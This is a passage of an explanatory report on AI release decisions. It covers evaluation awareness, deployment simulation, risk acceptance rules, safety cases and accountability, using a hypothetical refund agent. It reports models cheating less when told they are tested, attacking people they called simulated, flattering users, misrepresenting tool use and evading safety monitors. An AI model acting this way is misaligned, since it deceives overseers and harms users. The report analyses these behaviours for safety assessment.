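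*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice, reports a small experiment that bears on the second measurement. The researcher placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

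The work took a couple of days and used one very explicit sentence, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, an openly labelled test of Fable 5.2 could understate its cheating by a factor of about five. The true gap could be larger, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence. Fable 5.1 may have done the same, so the small difference in its results doesn't prove that it was unaware of being tested.

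A developer may dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. AISI faced this problem in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyber attack on real people unconnected to the test it was taking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

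Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is the right rule for a release review, because a model that mistakes a real person for a simulated one could do the same with a customer. Evaluation awareness therefore reduces confidence in good results more than in bad ones.

The retailer can check its own agent by running 500 conversations in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer named "Test User", and one written in the style of real messages. Suppose that in five of the obvious tests and fifteen of the realistic conversations, the agent falsely claims to have checked that an item was returned. The register should list the 3% rate from the realistic set as a minimum. Awareness of being tested probably matters less for honest mistakes, such as misreading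 a photograph, because an agent that cannot read the photograph will fail whether or not it detects a test.

The team should not multiply every correction together, because the corrections don't all apply to the same failures. Raising the upper limit of 65 wrong refunds a day fivefold for awareness and then by 60% for long conversations would give 520 a day, more than a quarter of all claims. It is more useful to list each range with its reason, so that the reviewers can see which gap is most worth closing.

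### Replaying real conversations

One way to close several of these gaps is to test the new model on conversations that customers have already had. OpenAI developed a method for this, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes under the name Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
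2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed automatic grader. The rate in the sample is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare.

The last step is the most unusual, because few pre-release tests produce a prediction that anyone can check later. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about the use of tools. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

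The method was also good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

The results for GPT-5.4 are less impressive. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model worked about as well overall. Deployment Simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Where rates had changed substantially, it came closer in eight of 11 cases, and these cases matter most for a release decision. The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts included a change to the method that they made after the model's release.

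One forecast was about 21 times too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, and estimate that the largest error would otherwise have been about 2.5-fold. This is plausible, and they have since changed the part of the software they suspect, but a reviewer should wait for the next release's results before relying on the 2.5-fold figure.

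The method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, by OpenAI's estimate. If the refund agent averages five messages per conversation, it will send 50,000 a day, so a failure at that rate would still occur about every four days. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the method alongside the monitoring of models in training and internal use, and covers fixed tests and adversarial auditing in separate parts.

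Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because an agent's replies depend on tools. A new model that repeats an old task with live tools could do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to an agent running on GPT-5.4. The imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

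To test realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real run and one simulated run and asked which was real. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time when it had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. The simulated runs came from a newer model, GPT-5.5, so the imitation can be realistic even for a model that did not carry out the original task. It is likely to be less realistic when the new model takes a very different path, because the original run then gives the imitating model less relevant information. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier tasks, and its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use.

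Past conversations also can't show how people will use capabilities the old system lacked. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. In the typical category, rates varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A forecast based on past conversations may therefore be out of date within months, even without a new model.

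The retailer has no earlier agent, but it has records of customers writing to its service staff. At 10,000 conversations a day, it could replay a month's worth, or 300,000, to the new agent using an imitation of the payment system. This would be a good way to look for wrong refusals, since the customers describe real faults in their own words and attach real photographs. The records would be little help in estimating the risk of prompt injection, because nobody hides instructions for a language model in a message to a human employee. Customers may also write differently once they know they are dealing with an agent.

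If the replay predicts 30 wrong refunds a day, an error of the typical size found at OpenAI, a factor of 1.5, would put the actual number between 20 and 45. That factor comes from ordinary chats with a different product, so the retailer should treat it as provisional and calculate its own after release. If the retailer buys an agent, it should ask whether the vendor has ever compared a forecast with what happened later.

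Outside assessors usually have no access to private conversations, but they can use public ones to predict a model's behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection dating from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. That is accurate enough to notice a large problem in a chatbot, but nobody has shown that the method works for agents.

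### A low risk for reasons that may not last

A conclusion about risk can be correct even when the evidence offered for it is weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the company did not intend. In support, Anthropic judged it unlikely that the models were hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely that severe misalignment ran through all their behaviour unnoticed. It also expected its safeguards to stop much of the harm from narrower faults. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than it believed.

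METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

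Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that embedded assessors received later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review's criticism of the methods is therefore more reliable than its agreement about the risk, because a reader can find a gap in an argument from the report alone but needs outside evidence to confirm that models are safe.

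Although both sides agree that the risk is low, their reasons matter because they determine how long that conclusion will last. A model that is safe because it lacks some ability may stop being safe when the developer improves it, and neither Anthropic nor METR could be sure that the existing tests would give a warning. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the margin may be small. METR had much greater access for this review, which dealt with the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

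The retailer should therefore add a column to its register for the reason each risk is rated low. The risk to gift recipients' addresses is rated low because the agent cannot read them, whichever model it runs on. The risk to other customer data is rated low because 300 attacks failed against one version of the agent. When the supplier replaces the model, the retailer can keep the first entry but has to test the second risk again.

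## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The refund agent's register now lists a range for each harm and a reason for each low rating. The retailer still needs an acceptance rule to decide whether 11 to 65 wrong refunds a day are too many, and the rules in use can lead to opposite decisions about the same agent.

### The rules in use

The simplest rule is a limit that the organisation sets before testing. Suppose the retailer's finance director caps losses from wrong refunds at $5,000 a day. The highest estimate from the tests is $3,900. Dishonest customers might obtain ten more wrong refunds a day, which would raise the estimate to $4,500, so the agent passes. Without a limit set in advance, a team that has worked on an agent for months and measures a 7% failure rate will tend to find reasons to accept it.

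The limit has to specify whether it applies to the measured failure rate or to the upper end of the interval around it. The agent wrongly refused 4% of valid claims from customers fluent in English, which is under the retailer's 6% limit, but the interval reaches 6.4%. If the upper end has to be below 6%, the agent narrowly fails. Another 400 test claims with the same failure rate would bring the upper end down to about 5.6%. A fixed limit also gives nobody a reason to improve an agent that already meets it, and a team that sets its own limit may pick one it knows it can meet.

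British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if the risk is already within a set limit. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

The retailer can apply this test to the disclosure of customer data. It could hide everything in the order records except what the customer bought, what they paid and when it arrived. Suppose 100 customers a day would then need help from staff, for example to correct a delivery address. At five minutes each and $25 an hour, that would cost about $76,000 a year. If each disclosure does $2,000 of harm, 73 disclosures a year, the highest estimate, would do $146,000 of harm. The true number might be much lower, but the safeguard would cost ten times the harm it prevented only if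 there were fewer than four disclosures a year, so the retailer would struggle to call it impracticable.

There is some reason to think this rule would catch real failures. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who led the Singapore Consensus, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But the rule permits a large risk whenever the safeguards are expensive enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines it with a ceiling. If an activity exposes members of the public to a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year, it should not normally go ahead, whatever the safeguards cost.

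Many managers would rather compare the agent with the people who do the job now. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than they do, rejecting it leaves the greater harm in place. But few organisations have measured their staff's mistakes. Suppose the retailer re-examines 5,000 old conversations and finds 25 wrong refunds, a rate of 0.5% compared with the agent's 0.3%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from staff being 0.1 percentage points better to the agent being 0.5 points better. At 10,000 conversations a day, the agent might pay anywhere from about ten more wrong refunds than staff would to fifty fewer. The retailer has to decide in advance whether the agent must be better than staff or just not much worse.

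The agent and the staff can also pose different risks even if their error rates are equal. An employee who misunderstands the refund policy affects only her own customers, while the agent would repeat that mistake in every conversation where it came up. Fraudsters deceive employees too, but they use other methods, so the staff's record is a poor guide to the risk of prompt injection.

A broader rule weighs all the benefits against all the harms, including benefits that error rates leave out, such as decisions at night. The result depends on what the agent is compared with. Letting the agent decide alone, instead of drafting decisions for staff to check, saves about 13 hours of checking a day, or $333. Wrong refunds have an expected loss of $1,800 a day, so drafting would be cheaper if staff caught more than about 18% of them. The retailer can estimate how many staff catch by planting 100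 wrong refunds among the drafts. If staff with a minute for each draft catch only ten, the confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 5% to just under 18%, and checking probably costs more than it saves. The danger of this rule is that it lets the retailer's savings offset its customers' losses.

Developers of the most capable models also consider what competitors have released. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the company's rules for severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and assess whether it meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm.

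Judging a system's risk against that of competitors' systems makes some sense for misuse, because withholding dangerous help prevents little harm if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. It doesn't make sense for harms that an organisation's own system causes, since a leak at another organisation doesn't make its own leak any less harmful. The comparison can also lead competitors to accept more and more risk. If each company in turn accepts 10% more risk than the last, the accepted risk nearly doubles after seven steps.

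In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), agrees that competition can drive such a race to the bottom but believes that companies can also raise each other's standards. He tells new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. He is describing his own company's strategy, so this is weak evidence that competition raises standards more than it lowers them.

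### Where the rules disagree on the refund agent

Suppose that staff wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims from each group of customers, and that competing shops already run agents that read full order records and make as many mistakes as this one.

| Risk | Fixed limit | Reasonably practicable | Compared with staff | Benefits against harms | Compared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | Accept, since the highest estimate is under $5,000 a day | Accept, since a quick check costs more than it saves | Accept if "not much worse" is enough | Accept | Accept |
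| Disclosure of customer data | Reject, since 300 failed attacks cannot show fewer than one disclosure a year | Hide most of the record | No useful comparison | Accept if the savings are large enough | Accept |
| Wrong refusals, fluent customers | Test 400 more claims | Accept with an easy appeal | Accept, at 4% against 5% | Accept | Accept |
| Wrong refusals, limited English | Reject, at 9% against a limit of 6% | Send the claims to staff | Reject, at 9% against 5% | Accept, since total wrong refusals fall | Accept |

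The rules agree on wrong refunds, where the retailer risks its own money, but differ where customers bear the harm. The two most permissive rules are the ones that let the retailer justify the risk by its total savings or by comparison with competitors, rather than by the effect on those customers.

### May one group's harm pay for another's gain?

Compared with staff, the agent would reduce wrong refusals from 90 a day to 81. They would fall from 81 to 65 among fluent customers but rise from 9 to 16 among customers with limited English, an increase that a manager who looked only at the total would miss.

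Economists have a version of this reasoning, the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation. The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses like this ignores the distinction between persons. For example, a customer who loses $60 gets nothing from the refund that a stranger receives.

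A complete ban on such trades would go too far, because almost any change to a service leaves somebody slightly worse off. It is more workable to allow them only if the organisation cannot reasonably avoid the harm, the loss is small and reversible, and the organisation actually compensates the people who bear it.

The refund agent fails the first of these conditions. Customers with limited English make about 200 claims a day, valid and invalid. Staff could decide them in about 17 hours for $417, preventing about seven wrong refusals. Each prevented refusal would cost $58, slightly less than the $60 the customer would lose if these claims have the same average value as the wrong refunds. If the agent decided these claims instead, its errors would keep falling on the same people, who may find it hardest to appeal.

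### The decision on the refund agent

The retailer should accept the risk of wrong refunds. It alone bears the loss, the payment software caps each refund at $200, and the highest estimate of the loss is within the limit the finance director set beforehand.

The retailer should not accept the current disclosure risk, because it cannot realistically run the 21,900 attacks needed to show fewer than one disclosure a year. It should remove the agent's access to full records and show it only the item, the price and the delivery date. An attacker could still learn what one customer bought, which matters if the purchase was something private, such as a pregnancy test, so the risk stays in the register with a lower severity.

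Customers with limited English should go to staff until the gap closes. The retailer should define in advance what counts as closed, so that the restriction isn't lifted early out of impatience. One reasonable definition is that the repaired agent wrongly refuses no more than 44 of 1,000 new valid claims from this group, which puts the upper end of the interval just under 6%, and that its rate of wrongful refusals is close to the rate for fluent customers. The retailer should ask customers, in several languages, whether they want to deal with a person, because guessing from names who has limited English would miss many of them and insult others.

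Fluent customers can use the agent once 400 more test claims have confirmed that it meets the limit. Wrongly refusing their claims is more tolerable because an appeal can reverse the refusal, but only if they appeal. If fewer than half of those wrongly refused appeal, staff should check every refusal before the agent sends it. Checking them all would take about 18 hours a day, for about 65 wrong refusals and 150 correct ones.

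Hiding the records and transferring customers with limited English will together take about 25 hours of staff time a day. The retailer would need both safeguards even if the agent only drafted decisions, because a one-minute check catches so few errors.

### How developers and governments state the rule

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework describes three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyber attacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control over a model. Its acceptance determination then runs in this order:

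1. Test the model to see whether it may have reached a new tier.
2. Check the result against other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and add a safety margin.
3. Judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, given the scale and probability of the harm that remains.
4. If the residual risk exceeds an acceptable level, do not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it.
5. If it does not, record why the risk is acceptable and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail.

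The fifth step is worth copying. The retailer could write, for example, that its reasoning about disclosure fails if anyone gives the agent access to addresses. The third step is harder for an outsider to follow. OpenAI counts an incident as severe if, for example, it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but the framework does not set a maximum probability for such an incident. An annual chance of either one in a hundred or one in a million could therefore pass as acceptable.

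The framework is also OpenAI's public summary under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the AI Act. Under Commitment 4, which covers risk acceptance, a developer that signs must define measurable tiers for the main risks, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. Its safety margin must allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that attackers get around. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

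Commitment 4 requires developers to explain their reasoning, but they still choose the tiers and decide what is acceptable. Under the Code, every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory, lists no tiers for it, and expects to rely mainly on measures such as monitoring after release. That is a fair description of an immature field, but it gives reviewers little to apply when deciding on a release.

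The 2026 Singapore Consensus, written with help from more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends stricter release criteria for agents as their autonomy and capability grow and their domain becomes more sensitive. For the refund agent, accurate drafts might be enough while staff send every reply. Once the agent pays refunds itself, the retailer should also require proof that refunds stay within the ceiling, and an agent with access to addresses would have to meet the disclosure limit as well. The Consensus does not give figures for these criteria. Bengio and colleagues list practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the research priorities for biological and chemical security, so the figures still need work even in that field.

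Safety policies at leading companies already set conditions for halting deployment when safeguards fall short, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It is harder to establish whether those conditions bind anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to do, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. It notes that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a means of holding companies to account. A condition such as "sufficient safeguards" does little to hold a company to account unless the company says what would count as insufficient.

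### Safety cases and their critics

One way to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable is to require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that its writers can defend and that applies to one particular setting. The writers start with a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence.

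For the refund agent, the main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe when deciding refunds of up to $200 for customers fluent in English. One supporting claim would be that no attacker can obtain a home address through it. The evidence for that supporting claim is the permission list exported from the system, not the attacks that failed in testing. A reviewer can therefore see at once that a new permission would undermine the claim, which would not be obvious from a file of test results.

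The use of safety cases spread after disasters. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit safety cases to a regulator. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. OpenAI has since made safety cases a goal for its own training runs. It says they are hard to make rigorous because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

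A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that the format encourages this mistake, since people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She wants analysts to look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

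Feakins and colleagues want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, which suggests that a company cannot yet simply follow an accepted model. But the retailer could partly correct the bias that Leveson describes, at little cost, by asking its outside tester to write the strongest case against release in no more than five pages. The reviewers would receive it together with the team's own case. If the tester's case is still weak after two weeks of work, that is modest evidence in the agent's favour.

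### GPT-4o: good numbers and uneasy testers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI described the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Its automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified flattery as the problem, and none of the tests for approving a release measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results and user feedback over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

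A fixed limit would not have helped, because nobody had set one for flattery. Weighing benefits against harms would have favoured release for a bad reason. The measure of benefit was users' approval, which a flattering model is likely to win, and nobody had measured the harm. The "reasonably practicable" rule works better here, because a short delay to find out what the testers had noticed would have been a small burden compared with a faulty release to hundreds of millions of people.

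OpenAI responded by promising to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user tests look good. This is a sensible correction, though a tester's vague unease can't hold up every release indefinitely. The retailer could make it a rule that when an experienced service employee says the agent's replies sound wrong, the release waits a week while two colleagues read 200 conversations and try to identify the fault.

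Bengio and colleagues list methods for measuring sycophancy, or flattery, among their research priorities. They also want real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a cautious, gradual rollout as in a clinical trial.

### GPT-6 Astra: a threshold reached, then a release

In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. It delayed parts of the model's development and release to run more tests and strengthen the safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level, and OpenAI released the model two days later. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert test, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser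 and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page.

This was consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't forbid releasing a system rated Critical but requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as before release. The fixed threshold was useful because it triggered delays and stricter controls that OpenAI might otherwise have skipped. But the decision to release still rested on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient, a standard with no numerical definition.

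The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, before counting other layers of protection such as classifiers. When researchers gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after release, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

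Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI still made monitoring one of its main protections for the release. It reasonably presents monitoring as a second layer behind the model's improved alignment, but that second layer had become weaker, and the company does not show how it combined the two changes into one estimate of the remaining risk.

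The most convincing safeguard restricted who could use the model's advanced cyber abilities. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, and that only a small group of testers initially had access to those abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would slow or stop some legitimate work, including that of defenders trying to repair their systems. This trade-off is easier to justify than the one between the refund agent's customers, because the defenders also benefit from fewer attacks and OpenAI planned to extend their access later.

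Two features of the rule itself are less reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. Rewriting a limit while a model is waiting for approval removes much of the benefit of having a fixed limit, even if the company has learned something that justifies a new rule. The highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* also has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold. Since Commitment 4 requires a tier that the model has not reached, OpenAI would seem to need a new tier for Astra's successors.

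### Anthropic: a safeguard below standard

In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson quotes him explaining that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also delayed giving one frontier model to all its staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

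Anthropic applied a fixed standard to the safeguard and made that standard stricter as the models became more capable, much as the Singapore Consensus recommends. Comparison with rivals would have supported the opposite decision, since OpenAI had already released a model with a Critical rating. The delay postponed some launches, which makes the explanation more believable than a statement that required no sacrifice from the company.

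But Amodei was also campaigning for laws that would slow the whole industry, and a voluntary pause supports that campaign. Amodei gives neither the standard nor the classifiers' results in the passage that Johnson quotes, so when Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered the standard.

The retailer can avoid that ambiguity with its own checker on outgoing replies. Before testing starts, the retailer writes in the register that the checker must stop at least 95 of 100 planted disclosures, and dates the entry. If the checker stops only 88, the retailer delays the release. Anyone who later changes the threshold must leave the old figure visible and give a reason.

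## Who makes the release decision and answers for it

The retailer has worked out which of the refund agent's risks it should accept, but someone still has to accept them. If the test lead and four senior managers all signed the same approval page, each might assume the others had checked the evidence. After an accident, each of the five could then say someone else should have noticed the fault.

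### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He preferred to judge each official by what that person did, knew and could have prevented. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish people for things they could not have known. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats the person who objected like the person who ignored the objection.

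Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors contributed, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safety locks used in earlier machines. An AI agent involves even more contributors, including the company that trained the model, which may know little about how a particular customer uses it.

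Several reviewers can also notice less together than one careful reviewer would alone. Suppose a careful reader of the evidence file has a 60% chance of spotting a serious gap. If three careful readers work independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them spots it. But if each skims the file because two others are reading it, and so has only a 20% chance, the chance that at least one spots it falls to 49%.

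When responsibility is unclear, blame often falls on the person closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of an operator who had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over with little practice in flying the aircraft by hand at that altitude.

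A later case shows why blame is hard to divide. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off when Uber's software was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez did bear some of the blame, because US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators.

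The retailer could easily create its own crumple zone. If staff checked one of the agent's drafts every minute, an employee would review 480 in a shift and might approve a bad refund near the end. The manager who decided that a minute was long enough should answer for that mistake before the employee does.

### One person accepts the risk

The usual remedy is for one named person to accept the residual risk, while everyone else attests only to what they know. The test lead, for example, can attest that the tests ran on the version proposed for release, but not that the agent is safe enough, because that also depends on how much harm the retailer is willing to cause, which isn't her decision.

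Naming a decision-maker achieves little unless that person can refuse the release. If the chief executive has already announced the launch date, the decision-maker may have the formal power to say no but will be reluctant to use it. The retailer should therefore not announce a date until the decision is made, and should make clear that a refusal needs no one else's approval.

The decision-maker also needs time to read the evidence. A 300-page file takes ten hours at two minutes a page, so if she has set aside only half an hour, she will be signing on trust. *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the US Department of Defense's instruction on engineering for defence programmes, calls for independent technical reviewers to have their final assessment ready for approval at least 30 days before a production decision. It also calls for these reviewers to come from outside the programme office and its direct chain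 of command.

The decision-maker's pay can undermine this accountability. For example, she might receive a $30,000 bonus if the agent launches by November. If she approves a bad agent, she might have a 10% chance of losing her job, which would cost her $100,000. Approving it would then have an expected cost to her of $10,000, while refusing it would cost her the $30,000 bonus. She would be financially better off approving the agent even if she expected it to cost customers a million dollars. A bonus for few complaints and low losses over the following year would be better, though she could still gain from complaints that nobody records.

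British banking provides some evidence that making named people responsible changes what they do. Since 2016, senior managers at banks have had written statements of their individual responsibilities. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, around 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to give their regulator a positive answer, so the figure is better evidence that they accept the regime than that it changes behaviour.

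A single decision-maker can still be wrong, and may know less about prompt injection than the engineers do. An advisory group can supply that knowledge without taking over the decision. Some organisations instead require two people to agree, so either can block a release. This protects against one reckless manager but brings back a small version of the many-hands problem, since each can blame the other. For the refund agent, one decision-maker and a few narrow vetoes seem better.

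### More risk, more senior approval

The head of an organisation cannot read the file for every release, so three public-sector schemes specify in advance who may accept which risks.

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, rates each hazard as a high, serious, medium or low risk based on its severity and probability. A hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if it is likely to occur sometime in the life of an item, and a serious one if it is unlikely but possible. Before anyone exposes people to the hazard, the lead systems engineer must document that the right official has accepted the risk. The Department of Defense lets a programme manager accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to a programme executive officer, and high risks to the top acquisition official of the military service or of the whole department.

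Under the standard, a users' representative must formally concur in the acceptance of a serious or high risk, and must hold a rank equivalent to that of the person accepting it. This is a useful precaution, because a junior representative would find it hard to refuse a general or a chief executive.

The standard also calls for the most thorough analysis and testing of software whose failure could contribute to the most serious hazards without anyone being able to intervene. If the team skips that work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager must then either fund the work or prepare the case for a senior official to accept a high risk. This rule is sensible because it prevents a team from keeping the decision at its own level by not looking for problems.

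In US civilian agencies, the person who accepts a system's risk is called the authorizing official. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this person as the official who can formally take responsibility for running a system, provided that its risk is acceptable. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37) lets this official delegate the preparation but not the decision or the signature. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of the corresponding NIST security control, requires a senior official to authorise a system before it starts operating, whether the system is in the low, moderate or high category.

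CA-6 also covers safeguards that a system inherits from elsewhere in the organisation. One official authorises the shared safeguard, and the official for each system that relies on it accepts its use in that system. The retailer's agent similarly relies on safeguards inside the supplier's language model. If the supplier weakens its filter against prompt injection, the retailer needs to know which of its own managers decided to depend on that filter.

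Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued in 2019, grades automated government decisions by their effects on people, from level I (small, brief and reversible) to level IV (very serious and permanent). As first issued, the directive required no special approval at levels I and II. Level III systems needed approval from the deputy head, the most senior civil servant in a department, and level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Departments determine the level themselves by answering a questionnaire. Publishing the answers allows outsiders to challenge them, but a department that wants to avoid seeking ministers' approval still has an incentive to choose answers that result in a lower level.

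| Scheme | Who approves the lower risks | Who approves the higher risks | A precaution to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military system safety | The programme manager | A programme executive officer, then the top acquisition official | Users' representatives of equal rank must concur |
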